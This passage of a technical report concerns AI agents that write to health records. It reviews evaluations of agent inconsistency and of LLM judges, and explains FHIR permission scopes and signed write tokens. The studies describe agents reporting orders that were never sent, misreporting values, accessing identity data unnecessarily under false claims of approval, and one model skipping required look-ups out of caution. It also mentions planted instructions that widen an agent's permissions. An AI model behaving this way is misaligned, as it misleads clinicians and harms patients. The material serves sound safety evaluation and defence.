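Most benchmarks run each task once. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested whether an agent given exactly the same request five times would place the same order each time. They took the first ten tasks from each of MedAgentBench's five write families and used two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each model at two temperatures, which set how much chance enters its choice of words. At 0.05 the model nearly always picks the most likely word, and at 0.7 it varies more. With five runs of each task in every setup, there were 1,000 runs in total.

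The comparison used the orders themselves, meaning the address and full contents of each write request, rather than scores. It included only tasks in which the agent sent an order in at least one of the five runs.

| | Qwen3-4B at 0.05 | Qwen3-4B at 0.7 | Llama-3.1-8B at 0.05 | Llama-3.1-8B at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an order in at least one run | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
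| Agent ordered on some runs only | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Clinical content differed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Average pass rate | 31% | 30% | 22% | 18% |

At the higher temperature, Llama-3.1-8B never placed the same set of orders in all five runs of a task. The clinical content changed between runs in 28 of the 43 tasks. The item code differed in 23 of these, a recorded value in 18, the medication in 5 and the dose in 3, and some tasks differed in more than one way. In 26 tasks, the agent sent an order on some runs and none on others. In 61 of the 72 runs without an order in those tasks, the agent declared that it had finished, so a user would have noticed nothing unusual.

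Much of this variation does not show in the benchmark's score. In 22 of the 43 tasks, the grader gave all five runs the same verdict even though the agent's orders differed. That verdict was nearly always a fail, so the agent failed in a different way each time.

Both models are small, with fewer than ten billion parameters, and the researchers ran compressed versions on a single consumer graphics card. The agents had to write the web requests themselves, as in the original benchmark. They failed most tasks, and no agent passed every run of a task while changing what it ordered from run to run. Bellibatlu and colleagues accept that a frontier model might show none of these effects. They chose small models because some hospitals cannot send patient data to an outside company and have to run a model on their own hardware. Their results show that orders can vary in this way, but the rates are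 specific to these two models.

Some evidence suggests that stronger models are inconsistent too. In PhysicianBench, GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of tasks in an average run but only 28% in all three runs. The second figure would also be 46.3% if the model always completed or always failed each task, and about 10% if it had the same independent chance of success on every task in every run. The actual figure lies between these, so the model probably solves some tasks reliably and others only occasionally. However, these figures reflect task outcomes, and a failed outcome may have nothing to do with the order.

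Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical output. When the server handled one request at a time, Bellibatlu and colleagues got identical text from 20 repeated calls in each of 12 test conditions. When it also handled other traffic, as a hospital's server would, 4 of the 12 conditions produced more than one text. This happens because a server processes simultaneous requests in batches, and the batch affects how the computer rounds its numbers. The tests used short clinical questions, so they do not show that a medical order would change.

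A doctor who tells an agent to "order the usual referral" has approved only an instruction, which the agent may turn into different orders on different days. To rule this out, the doctor has to approve the finished order.

### A second model as reviewer

A developer could have another language model, called a judge, check each write. To test this idea in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) collected 193 correct runs from agents and scripted solutions. The runs covered MedAgentBench and 15 extra tasks on replacing magnesium and potassium. She then made 416 faulty copies, each with a single error of one of eight types, and had six open models with between 8 and 120 billion parameters judge both versions.

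A judge that flags everything will catch every error, so a detection rate alone means little. Ghafouri's main measure subtracts the false alarms:

Δ = P(flag | faulty run) − P(flag | correct run)

A judge that cannot tell the two apart scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1.

The judges' performance depended most on the information they were given. Judges given only the task and the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs, and their Δ was about zero. Many of the planted errors left the final answer unchanged, so these judges had little chance of detecting them. Judges that were also given the agent's tool calls began to recognise errors but still flagged about 40% of correct runs. Adding the record server's responses reduced false alarms to 7% and raised Δ by a further 0.39. For example, a judge needs the patient's potassium level to assess whether an order for potassium makes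 sense.

Showing the judges the agent's reasoning did not improve their performance overall. It lowered Δ by 0.18 for values that the agent had misreported, perhaps because a confident explanation made the wrong number look plausible. Misreported values were the hardest errors to catch with or without the reasoning. Ghafouri read 40 verdicts in which a judge had called a run with a misreported value safe. In nine of them, the judge's explanation included a statement that the value contradicted the record.

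She also wrote a rule-based checker, an ordinary program that compares each step with the full record. For instance, it verifies the patient's identity and checks for the laboratory result that should precede an order.

| Planted error | Cases | Caught by the checker | Caught by most judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
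| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Order decision contradicts the laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Order reported as done but never sent | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 71% | 87% |

The checker and the judges missed different errors. The checker had no rule for what a code meant, so it accepted a valid code for the wrong test, but the judges noticed that the code did not fit the task. Together they caught 97% of the errors. MedAgentBench's own grader caught 91%, but it accepted all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check, and it depends on reference answers that a hospital would not have.

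The 97% figure probably overstates how well the checker and judges perform together. Ghafouri included a run in the set of correct runs only if it passed the checker, so the study cannot measure how often the checker would flag a sound order. She gives no false-alarm rate for the checker and judges together. The errors were also artificial and introduced one at a time, and scripts rather than agents produced 32 of the 34 correct runs with medication orders.

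False alarms would be a serious problem in a clinic, where most writes are presumably correct. If 1% of runs contained an error, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would point to a real error. If 5% of runs did, 63% would. When three in four warnings are false, clinicians may stop reading them, as happens with allergy alerts.

Using more judges, or more specialised ones, does not easily solve the problem. Combining all six raised Δ only to about 0.85, from 0.81 for the best single judge, because the judges tended to miss the same errors. MedGemma 27B, a version of Google's Gemma 3 27B trained for medicine, did worse than the general model. It was the only judge to miss dangerous overdoses, failing to catch four of the nine cases in which the dose was ten times too high.

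Two open models, gpt-oss 120B and Qwen3 32B, each attempted all 315 tasks twice with no errors planted in their runs. The benchmark's grader passed 48% of the gpt-oss runs and 45% of the Qwen3 runs. Of all 1,260 runs, 25% broke at least one of the checker's rules, mostly because the agent skipped a laboratory check, placed an incorrect order, or reported an action it never submitted. In nine of the runs that passed the grader, the agent was right to order nothing, but only by luck, because it had never looked up the laboratory result that justified the decision.

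A judge that must approve a write before the server stores it would have less information than Ghafouri's judges had, because they reviewed completed runs. It could still compare a proposed dose with the laboratory result, but it could not check whether the agent would later misreport what it had done.

### Hyperscribe in clinical use

Evidence from real visits is more limited. The fullest account is of Hyperscribe, Canvas Medical's system for turning a recorded visit into chart changes. Shah and colleagues analysed 107 comments that clinicians sent during or soon after visits between September and December 2025. Forty-two were about the system failing to produce the right structured changes, typically a treatment plan that was too short or a questionnaire with gaps. Eight were about remarks attributed to the wrong speaker. Error reports fell from 79% of comments in September to 30% in December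 as the developers corrected the faults.

These counts cannot be turned into error rates, because nobody knows how many faulty entries received no comment. The comments came from early adopters, who may watch the software more closely than later users will. Canvas employees also wrote much of the analysis.

The company also ran a controlled evaluation. Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 scoring guides for 823 cases, most of them from real visits, and the developers scored seven versions of the system against the guides. The median score rose from 84% to 95%, mostly when the developers switched to newer language models. Even then, a quarter of the notes scored about 80% or lower.

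In the same evaluation, the system completed 99.6% of its attempts to generate a note. Errors initially affected 6.6% of attempts, mainly because the output was in an unexpected format, but retries fixed most of them. The 99.6% figure therefore measures whether the software produced a note, and it would include any notes that recorded the wrong person's illness.

The reviewing clinicians reported many cases where the system recorded a clinician's personal anecdote as part of the patient's history. Shah and colleagues also mention an investigation into data that had crossed from one patient to another, with the cause still unclear.

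Agents may act without noticing patient-identity errors, as clinical agents did in a 2026 study by Klang and colleagues, cited by Bellibatlu and colleagues. *Clinical Agents Don't Care*, a preprint on the same question, describes a test with real emergency department data in which agents had to copy diagnosis codes from visit headers into patient records. Ordinary code is better suited to catching these errors. Ghafouri's checker found all 60 wrong-patient errors by comparing identifiers.

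### Writes that nobody requested

None of these studies measures how often agents make side-effect writes. The benchmarks measure only whether an agent correctly does a task the user has set.

A few results come close to measuring how often agents make unwanted entries. In three of MedAgentBench's families of write tasks, the right response is sometimes to order nothing. Bellibatlu and colleagues found an agent that placed an order on only some runs, but in these families the mistake could have been either a missing order or an unnecessary one, and they did not separate the two. Ghafouri planted orders that the laboratory results did not justify, which tests how well a reviewer detects errors, not how often agents make them. Hyperscribe made real unwanted entries when it recorded anecdotes as patients' history, but no rate is given for them.

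The closest experiment concerns reading records rather than writing to them. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, gave agents three tools. Two returned clinical information and laboratory results, and the third returned identifying details such as the patient's name, address and insurance number. The third tool's description told agents to use it only when a task required it, and some tasks, such as checking for drug interactions, did not. The researchers ran 374,000 trials on synthetic patients with five models, varying the privacy policy in the system prompt and the wording of the user's request.

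DeepSeek V4 Pro used the identity tool in 24.4% of the trials that did not require it, Qwen3.6-Plus in 18.8% and GPT-OSS-120b in 10.5%. These averages include requests that pushed the agent to gather more than it needed. When the user only asked the clinical question, the rates were 0.3% to 1.3%. When the user claimed, without evidence, that all tool calls had already been approved, they rose to 43% to 76%.

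The two strongest models did much better. Claude Opus 4.8 never used the identity tool unnecessarily. GPT-5.5 did so in 0.5% of trials with an ordinary prompt, in 20.9% with a system prompt to gather everything available, and in none under either privacy policy. But under the milder policy, Claude Opus 4.8 skipped 15.4% of the identity look-ups that other tasks required. An agent equally cautious about writing would leave some requested changes undone.

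These results don't show how the same models would behave with a write tool. They may be less likely to change a record than to read one. The effect of a false claim of approval is still a concern, because the same claim about a write could come from a patient, a colleague or a line planted in a document.

Lee and colleagues also tested gates, which allow or block each tool call before it runs, on 5,188 calls that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the strictest policy. As its own gate, DeepSeek V4 Pro allowed 0.9% of the unnecessary calls and blocked 1.3% of the necessary ones. Claude Opus 4.8 allowed no unnecessary calls and blocked 0.6% of the necessary ones. These results are a best case, because both gates were given the researchers' definition of a necessary call. The researchers did not test the gates against instructions planted in documents or agents that try again after a refusal.

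Researchers could test for side-effect writes directly with much the same design. They would give an agent a tool for changing the record, present it with conversations that call for no change, such as the one about the brother's penicillin allergy, and count how often it writes anyway.

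## Permission scopes in health-record interfaces and what they can limit

A hospital can decide in advance which kinds of change its record server will accept from an AI agent. FHIR systems do this mainly through the scopes on the agent's access token. An agent whose token covers only laboratory results cannot delete an allergy, even if something in a referral letter leads it to try. These limits are useful because nobody has measured how often agents change records unasked, so hospitals cannot plan around a known error rate.

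### From registration to the first request

SMART on FHIR applies OAuth to health records. It adds a shared vocabulary of scopes and a way to tell an app which patient's chart is open. HL7's *SMART App Launch* is the main specification. Suppose a clinic wants its agent to read a patient's laboratory results and to add the blood pressures she measures at home. The process has five steps:

1. The developer registers the app with the clinic's authorisation server, which assigns a client ID and records the web address to which it may return users.
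2. Someone launches the app. If this happens inside the EHR, the EHR passes the app a `launch` value that identifies the current session. An app that starts elsewhere requests the scope `launch/patient`, and the user selects a patient during sign-in.
3. The app sends the user's browser to the sign-in page with a list of the scopes it wants. It also sends a code challenge, which is the hash of a random secret that the app keeps to itself.
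4. The user signs in and approves the request. Some servers let the user remove individual scopes at this point, including the one from the software company Medplum.
5. The app exchanges the server's one-time code and its own secret for an access token, which it then attaches to its FHIR requests. The server hashes the secret and compares the result with the challenge, so a thief who intercepts only the code cannot use it.

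For a home blood pressure agent, the request in step 3 could look like this, with line breaks and spaces added for legibility:

```
GET /authorize?response_type=code
  &client_id=home-bp-agent
  &redirect_uri=https://agent.clinic.example/callback
  &scope=launch/patient patient/Observation.rs patient/Observation.c
  &aud=https://fhir.clinic.example
  &state=x7Qp
  &code_challenge=...
  &code_challenge_method=S256
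```

The server's reply in step 5 contains the token and the patient's identifier:

```json
{
  "access_token": "...",
  "token_type": "Bearer",
  "expires_in": 3600,
  "scope": "launch/patient patient/Observation.rs patient/Observation.c",
  "patient": "2087"
}
```

The `patient` value limits every scope that begins with `patient/` to one patient's chart. If a clinician opens a second chart and continues in the same chat, and the app obtains a new token for the second patient, the server should refuse a write that still carries the first patient's identifier. This protection fails if the app keeps using the old token, because the server then accepts the second patient's data into the first patient's chart.

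The app also needs to check the `scope` value it receives, because the server may grant different access from what the app requested. In HL7's example, an app asks for full access to a patient's allergies. The server might let it only read them, only change them, or read and change the entire chart. The program running an agent can discard a token that allows more access than the task requires.

The user's own permissions still apply, so the server may reject a write that the scope appears to allow. A search may also succeed but omit entries that the user is not allowed to see. An agent searching for allergies could easily mistake such a partial list for a complete one.

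### How to read a scope

A scope in the current syntax, version 2, has a prefix, a resource type and a set of letters. In `patient/Observation.rs`, the prefix `patient` limits access to the patient in context, `Observation` is the FHIR type for measurements and test results, and `rs` permits reading and searching. The available letters are:

| Letter | Operation | Example for a blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
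| `c` | Create | Add a new reading |
| `r` | Read | Open a reading whose identifier the app already has |
| `u` | Update | Replace or alter a stored reading |
| `d` | Delete | Remove a reading |
| `s` | Search | Find all readings for the patient |

The scope `patient/Observation.c` lets an app add observations but not read them, because write access does not include read access. An agent with only this scope could record a blood pressure reading but could not see earlier ones.

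The letters must appear in the order `cruds`, and a server may reject any other order. This prevents servers from misreading scopes written in version 1 of the syntax, which used whole words, as in `patient/Observation.read`. Without the rule, a server might treat `read` as a string of letters, recognise `r` and `d`, and grant permission to delete.

Version 1 used a single suffix, `.write`, for all changes. Servers that still accept it treat it as `.cud` (create, update and delete), so a developer who copies an old example to add blood pressure readings also requests permission to overwrite and delete them.

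The prefix determines whose records the scope covers. `patient/` covers a single patient, while `user/` covers every record the signed-in person can access, which for a hospital doctor may be thousands of charts. `system/` is for software that runs without a user, such as a program that monitors laboratory results overnight. A clinician's agent with `user/AllergyIntolerance.cud` could edit the allergies of any patient whose record the clinician may edit, even if the conversation concerns only one patient.

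A developer can replace the resource type in a scope with an asterisk. `patient/*.rs` permits an app to read everything about the patient, including types of data that the server does not offer yet. A patient who approves it today might share genetic results if the clinic adds them next year. HL7 advises developers not to use wildcards merely for convenience, but its table of examples lists `patient/*.cruds` for reading all available data about a patient, even though that scope also permits creating, updating and deleting data.

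Another source of excess access is `offline_access`, a scope that gives the app a refresh token for obtaining new access tokens after the user has left. Combined with a write scope, it lets an agent change a chart a week after the user approved access. The alternative, `online_access`, works only while the user remains online.

Version 2 can also narrow a scope with a search parameter. This scope covers laboratory results but no other observations:

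```
patient/Observation.rs?category=http://terminology.hl7.org/CodeSystem/observation-category|laboratory
```

The same scope appears in HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*, which adapts FHIR to American requirements. The guide also requires servers to publish the scopes they support, so a developer can check whether a server offers the narrower version before building an agent.

### A minimal set for the blood pressure agent

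The authorisation request above was broader than the task, since it let the agent read every observation. A tighter set would be:

```
launch/patient
patient/Observation.rs?category=http://terminology.hl7.org/CodeSystem/observation-category|laboratory
patient/Observation.c?code=http://loinc.org|85354-9
```

LOINC code 85354-9 identifies a blood pressure panel. This set of scopes covers one patient and does not let the agent update or delete data, or act after the user has left.

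The last line may not work on every server. The syntax allows a search parameter after `c`, but HL7's examples only narrow reading and searching, and HL7 has not yet settled on a common set of parameters that servers must support. If a server cannot narrow writes, the clinic has to grant plain `patient/Observation.c`. HL7 lists this scope for adding blood pressures and notes that "the permission is broader than the goal", because the app could also add any other observation.

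Narrowing is also weaker for writes than for reads, because an agent that creates an entry supplies the label that the server checks, whereas in a search for laboratory results the server filters stored entries by labels that somebody else assigned. A server that enforces the last scope would reject an entry coded as a blood glucose but accept a glucose value that the agent had miscoded as a blood pressure, unless it had other checks on the contents.

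A very small set of scopes can cause problems. If the connection drops after the agent sends a reading, the agent cannot check whether the server stored it without permission to read blood pressures. The agent could resend the reading without risking a duplicate by using FHIR's conditional create, in which the server adds an entry only if it finds no match. Medplum requires search permission for this because the server's response depends on a search, so the clinic would need to add a search scope for blood pressures.

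Medplum's server requires both read (`r`) and update (`u`) permission for a partial update with PATCH, because the response includes the stored entry. An agent with only `u` has to use PUT, which replaces the whole entry, and it cannot read that entry first. Withholding read access from an agent that can edit entries therefore makes accidental data loss more likely.

FHIR lets a client combine several operations in a batch or transaction, which it sends as a single POST to the server's base address. SMART has no separate scope for these requests, and HL7 tells servers to validate each operation inside them. If a server or gateway checks only the outer POST, an agent permitted only to create observations could delete one by including the deletion in a batch.

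### Agents that run without a user

Some agents have no user at the keyboard, for instance one that sorts incoming laboratory results overnight. SMART Backend Services covers this case. The developer generates a pair of cryptographic keys and registers the public key with the hospital. To obtain an access token, the program writes a short message called a client assertion, signs it with the private key and sends it to the authorisation server. Decoded, the message looks like this:

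```json
{
  "iss": "https://lab-agent.example",
  "sub": "https://lab-agent.example",
  "aud": "https://fhir.hospital.example/token",
  "jti": "a91f-0047",
  "iat": 1796040000,
  "exp": 1796040300
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) and subject (`sub`) are both the program itself, and `aud` is the address of the server that should accept the message. `jti` is a unique identifier that lets the server recognise a repeated message. The last two values are times in seconds, here five minutes apart, which is the longest lifetime the specification allows for an assertion. The specification also recommends a five-minute lifetime for the access token that the program receives in return.

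Short token lifetimes help against theft but do little to limit an agent's mistakes, because the agent's program has the private key and can request a new token every five minutes. Even with a single token, an agent writing once per second could make 300 changes before the token expired.

No person approves the scopes when an agent connects with system-level access. The hospital sets a policy for the agent in advance, and `system/*.cruds` then grants full access within that policy. The policy is the only limit on which patients' records the agent can change. If the hospital leaves it broad, no clinician's permissions restrict the agent further.

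Under Backend Services, each hospital has to obtain each developer's key separately. UDAP (Unified Data Access Profiles) replaces this exchange with certificates. A certificate authority that the hospital trusts checks the organisation behind a client and issues the certificate. The client attaches it to its signed assertion, and the hospital verifies the chain of signatures back to the authority, so it can recognise a client it has never dealt with before. The certificate identifies who operates the software, which is useful after an incident, but it is not evidence that the agent writes accurately.

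### Exchanging a broad token for a narrower one

An agent may perform many small tasks under one sign-in, and few of them need every permission that the user approved. With OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693), a program sends its existing token to the authorisation server as a `subject_token`, names the scopes it wants, and receives another token. A clinic could keep a clinician's broad token in a gateway, out of the agent's reach. When the agent needs to summarise laboratory results, the gateway exchanges the broad token for one that permits only reading those results and attaches it to the agent's requests.

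The standard does not require the new token to be narrower, so the clinic has to configure its server to enforce that limit. The arrangement also works only if the agent cannot access the broad token or the exchange itself. Otherwise, an instruction planted in a document could lead the agent to request broader permissions.

The Argonaut Project, a collaboration that develops and tests FHIR specifications, is using token exchange for a different purpose. A patient with records at five hospitals normally has to sign in at each one to connect an app. The project's draft *Permission Ticket Architecture* (5 August 2026) would let the app present one signed document, a Permission Ticket, to all five.

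A trusted issuer checks the patient's identity and what she has agreed to share, then signs a ticket. The ticket contains the issuer's name, the intended audience, an expiry time, the patient's identifying details and an `access` object that lists the permitted scopes. For access by patients and their delegates, the ticket must be bound to one client, through either a fingerprint of the client's key or its identity in a trust framework such as UDAP, so that a different app cannot redeem a stolen ticket.

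To redeem a ticket, the app sends it to a hospital's token endpoint with a separate signed assertion that identifies the app. The hospital verifies both signatures, checks that it trusts this issuer for this type of ticket, and confirms the expiry time, audience and binding. If the ticket can be revoked, the hospital looks up its status and rejects the request if it gets no answer. It then compares the patient's details with its own records and rejects the request unless it finds exactly one match.

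The resulting access token covers only what five separate limits all permit:

granted = requested scopes ∩ ticket ∩ client's permissions ∩ rules for the ticket type ∩ hospital's policy

An app can receive at most the overlap between the data it requests and the data its ticket covers. If it requests observations and diagnoses but the ticket covers observations and immunisations, it can receive observations at most. A hospital must also reject any ticket whose `access` object contains a limit the hospital does not recognise, because ignoring the limit would release more data than the issuer authorised.

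Mandel (2026) suggests in *Proposal 003* that apps obtain tickets through an ordinary SMART launch at the issuer. The app would add a scope named `permission_ticket` to its request, and the issuer would return the signed tickets with the usual access token. Developers could reuse most of their existing code.

Permission Tickets are of limited use for controlling writes. The Argonaut Project's draft, *SMART Permission Tickets*, defines `access` as what a client may read or search, and every scope in its examples ends in `.rs`, which stands for read and search. Its four ticket types cover patients' access to their own records, access by their delegates, insurers' handling of claims, and insurers' queries about gaps in the quality of care. A ticket could express permission to write, since it uses the same letters as any SMART scope, but the draft has no rules for writes, and none of its three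 open design questions concerns them.

Two of the draft's choices would also be unsafe for approving a single change. First, an app may present a ticket any number of times before it expires, and a hospital must not reject it just because it has been used before. The recommended lifetime is one to four hours for interactive use and up to a year for standing permission. Reuse is convenient for collecting records, but someone who approves one new prescription does not want the approval to work twice. Second, the access token the app then receives is an ordinary bearer token, even when the ticket was bound to one client.

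The draft does not distinguish software that acts autonomously, such as an AI agent, from software that a person operates. The hospital or the trust framework decides whether to admit an agent. A hospital that wants different rules for agents would have to identify them at registration, because the ticket does not identify the client as an agent.

### What a scope cannot express

A scope covers a category of changes. For example, `patient/Observation.c` lets an agent record a patient's blood pressure as 142 over 88, but also lets it enter 412 over 88 by mistake or record her husband's reading under her name. Better syntax would not prevent such errors, because the user approves the scope at launch, before anyone knows what the agent will try to write.

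The same limit applies to the allergy example. If the clinic never wants its agent to record allergies, withholding the scope prevents the false penicillin entry. But if recording allergies is part of the agent's job, it needs `patient/AllergyIntolerance.c`, which also lets it enter the brother's allergy in the patient's record. Scopes are therefore most effective against changes outside the agent's job. They do much less to prevent errors in its normal work, which the available evidence suggests are common.

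A scope also cannot hold a write for approval, and SMART scopes have no letter for proposing a change. The server checks the token and either processes the request or refuses it. Some record systems keep an order unsigned until a clinician acts, but that pause comes from the order workflow, not the scope.

A clinic could reduce the risk of unintended writes by giving the agent a read-only token and having the app request `patient/Observation.c` only after the patient had confirmed her reading. This would prevent writes before she confirmed it. The new token would still allow the agent to create any observation, in any number, until it expired, so the server could not check whether the entry it received was the one the patient had confirmed.

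OAuth Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) would let the app describe the change itself. The standard adds a parameter called `authorization_details`, which contains structured data in place of a short label. Its best-known use is in banking, where an app can request permission to pay a stated amount to a stated account. A clinic could define an equivalent for blood pressures:

```json
{
  "type": "https://clinic.example/record-observation",
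  "locations": ["https://fhir.clinic.example"],
  "actions": ["create"],
  "patient": "2087",
  "code": "85354-9",
  "systolic": 142,
  "diastolic": 88,
  "measured": "2026-11-03T09:20:00-05:00"
}
```

The authorisation server could show these details on its approval page, so the patient would see "142 over 88" instead of a request to add observations. The record server could then compare the incoming entry with the approved details and reject it if anything differs.

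RFC 9396 standardises the container and a few common fields such as `type`, `locations` and `actions`. Whoever defines a type has to specify the rest, so the clinic and its EHR vendor would need to agree on the clinical fields and program both servers to check them. The standard does not by itself make a token single-use, so an app could send the approved blood pressure twice and create two identical entries unless the server tracked the tokens it had already accepted. Approving every reading this way could also become tedious for a patient who measures her blood pressure twice a day.

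### What US rules require

Scopes matter only where a record system offers an interface for writing, and American certification rules do not generally require one. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, sets the criteria for certified record software. Medicare's Promoting Interoperability Program requires hospitals to have certified software, and those that don't participate face lower payments, as National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified system.

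The certification criterion for a standardised FHIR interface, § 170.315(g)(10), requires software to return data about individual patients and groups of patients, but not to accept changes. A vendor can therefore sell a certified product with no FHIR write operations, so whether an agent can add a blood pressure reading depends on what the vendor offers. Newer certification criteria cover electronic prior authorisation, but these concern exchanges with insurers and do not give outside software a general ability to edit charts.

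ONC's HTI-5 final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removed 14 of the 60 criteria in its certification programme, revised seven and left 39 unchanged, including the FHIR criterion. ONC wants future requirements to "move beyond read-only interactions", according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). This is a statement of intent, with no date or list of the writes that vendors would have to support.

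One of the deleted criteria, "patient health information capture", covers recording information that patients send in electronically. The deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027. Vendors may keep the function, and ONC expects them to keep widely adopted features without a mandate. HTI-5 also removed requirements for vendors to document predictive decision-support tools and manage their risks. According to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), hospitals and clinicians objected that this would leave them to vet AI products themselves.

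Separate rules against information blocking limit how far hospitals and vendors may refuse access. Information blocking is a practice likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information, unless a law requires the practice or an exception covers it. ONC (2025) stated in December that obstructing automated tools, including agentic AI, could count as information blocking. A hospital that refused all agents only because they were automated would therefore take a legal risk. The test is more lenient for care providers, who are liable only if they know that a practice is unreasonable, than for vendors, who are liable if they should have known that it would interfere.

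McDermott Will & Schulte's *ASTP's HTI-5 Relaxes Certification Criteria While Tightening Information Blocking Exceptions* describes an information blocking exception that allows a refusal when a third party wants to modify records. The exception does not apply when a care provider makes the request to a company that handles records on its behalf, so an EHR vendor cannot use it to stop a hospital customer from connecting an agent. A hospital can use it to refuse an outside developer whose app wants to edit charts.

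The proposed version of HTI-5 would have removed this exception. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep it, according to EIN Presswire's *AHA shares recommendations with ASTP/ONC on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The final rule left all the information-blocking regulations unchanged. ONC also did not adopt its proposal to include autonomous AI in the definitions of access and use, but the existing prohibition still applies when the requester is an automated system.

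As of late 2026, a hospital needs a good reason to deny an agent read access but has a specific ground for refusing many write requests. If it allows writes, it can probably require extra credentials for them, since another exception protects security measures that address a specific risk and apply to everyone consistently. ONC is still considering the proposals it left out, and has said that it may finalise them separately, propose them again or include them in another federal rule. Its next proposed rule, HTI-6, could appear before the end of the year.

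## How a short-lived signed write token works

An agent sends a write token with each change, in addition to its access token. The write token shows that an issuer the hospital trusts allowed one kind of change, for one patient, a few minutes ago. It is short text with named fields and a cryptographic signature that reveals any alteration.

### The fields and the misuse each prevents

Suppose a nurse tells a charting agent to record a blood pressure of 142 over 88 for patient 2087. Decoded, a write token for this change could look like this:

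```json
{
  "iss": "https://approvals.hospital.example",
  "aud": "https://fhir.hospital.example",
  "agent": "charting-agent",
  "user": "Practitioner/318",
  "patient": "Patient/2087",
  "operation": "create Observation",
  "iat": 1793715900,
  "exp": 1793716200,
  "jti": "5f0c9a1e7b3d42688e14d07ac2b96f35"
}
```

The two times, given in seconds since the start of 1970, are 9:25 and 9:30 a.m. on 3 November 2026 in New York. `jti` holds the nonce, a random value that the issuer uses only once. The names `iss`, `aud`, `iat`, `exp` and `jti` come from the JSON Web Token (JWT), a widely used format, and the other four are specific to this example.

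| Field | Misuse that the server can refuse |
|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | Someone presents a token from a test system or another organisation |
| `aud` (audience) | A token for the training copy of the record reaches the live one |
| `agent` | A scheduling program uses a token it found in a log |
| `user` | One clinician's agent uses a token issued for another clinician |
| `patient` | The agent puts the reading in a different chart |
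| `operation` | The agent uses permission to add a reading to delete an allergy |
| `iat` (issued at) | A misconfigured issuer produces a token that lasts a year, which the server detects by comparing `iat` with `exp` |
| `exp` (expiry) | Someone uses a forgotten token the next day |
| `jti` (nonce) | The agent stores the same reading twice with one token |

A field helps only if the issuer fills it from a source that the model cannot influence. WorkOS's *Step-up authentication for AI agents* (2026), a tutorial from a company that sells sign-in software, takes the user's identity from the verified access token and never from tool-call arguments, because an agent that can name the user can impersonate anyone. Similarly, if an agent that has mixed up two charts supplies the patient identifier, the token will contain the wrong one and every later check will pass. The issuer should take the identifier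 from the chart that the nurse has open.

None of these fields contains the reading, so the server would accept 412 over 88 with this token. Several designs therefore add a payload digest, a short fingerprint of the exact change. WorkOS calls the digest the part that developers skip and the one that matters most. Its sample code works for the tutorial's simple arguments but would fail for a FHIR resource, because it ignores any nested field whose name does not also appear at the top level. A blood pressure's two numbers are nested inside components, so the code would produce the same digest for 142 over 88 as for 412 over 88.

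### Signing

The issuer writes the fields out as a string of bytes and computes a tag from them with a secret key K:

tag = HMAC-SHA256(K, encoded fields)

token = base64url(encoded fields) + "." + base64url(tag)

Base64url encodes bytes as letters, digits, hyphens and underscores, which are allowed in a web header. The tag is always 32 bytes long, or 43 characters in this form. If someone changes `Patient/2087` to `Patient/2088`, the tag no longer matches.

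The issuer and the server have to agree on the exact bytes being signed. docs.rs' *pmcp_code_mode/token.rs*, the source code of an approval token for MCP servers, joins its fields with vertical bars before signing them. This is safe only if no field can contain a bar. Otherwise user `a|b` in session `c` produces the same string, and so the same tag, as user `a` in session `b|c`. The developers also changed the spelling of a risk level from "Low" to "LOW", so tokens signed with the old spelling fail verification.

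The key must also be hard to guess. The code on docs.rs rejects keys shorter than 16 bytes.

### The server's checks

When a write request arrives, the record server or a gateway in front of it acts as the enforcement point and makes these checks:

1. It decodes the token and rejects the request if a field is missing.
2. It verifies the tag. The comparison should take equally long wherever the first difference lies, because an attacker could otherwise work out a valid tag piece by piece from the response times.
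3. It compares the issuer and audience with its own settings.
4. It compares the issue and expiry times with its clock, and the interval between them with the longest lifetime it allows.
5. It compares the agent and user with those in the access token, and the patient and operation with the request itself.
6. It looks for the nonce in a store of spent nonces. If the nonce is there, it rejects the request. If not, it adds the nonce and carries out the write.

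If the agent sends the nurse's reading at 9:26, all six checks pass. A second request with the same token at 9:27 fails at step 6. A request to put the reading in patient 2088's chart fails at step 5, and a request sent at 9:35 fails at step 4.

Some systems check the time before the tag, including the code on docs.rs and a filter that Crawbl documents for its own web requests. This saves a little computation on stale requests and is harmless as long as every check comes before the write. The server should check the nonce last, because if it recorded nonces before verifying tags, a forged token with a copied nonce could cause it to reject the genuine token.

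Step 3 requires an exact match. HL7's *Security for Scalable Registration, Authentication, and Authorization* warns that software cannot rely on another system to treat `https://FHIR.example.com:443` and `https://fhir.example.com` as the same address. A server that ignored such differences might accept an address the issuer did not intend.

Step 4 has to allow for clocks that disagree. If the record server's clock is 20 seconds slow, a token that arrives immediately appears to come from the future. Servers therefore accept a small difference s:

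iat − s ≤ now ≤ exp + s

Crawbl allows 30 seconds on top of a two-minute window. HL7 has added time synchronisation to its checklist for organisations that exchange records under its security guide.

The server has to keep each used nonce until exp + s. If it deleted nonces at exp, someone could reuse a token in the 30 seconds after exp. The store can stay small. An agent that makes ten writes a minute with five-minute tokens has about 55 nonces in it at any moment.

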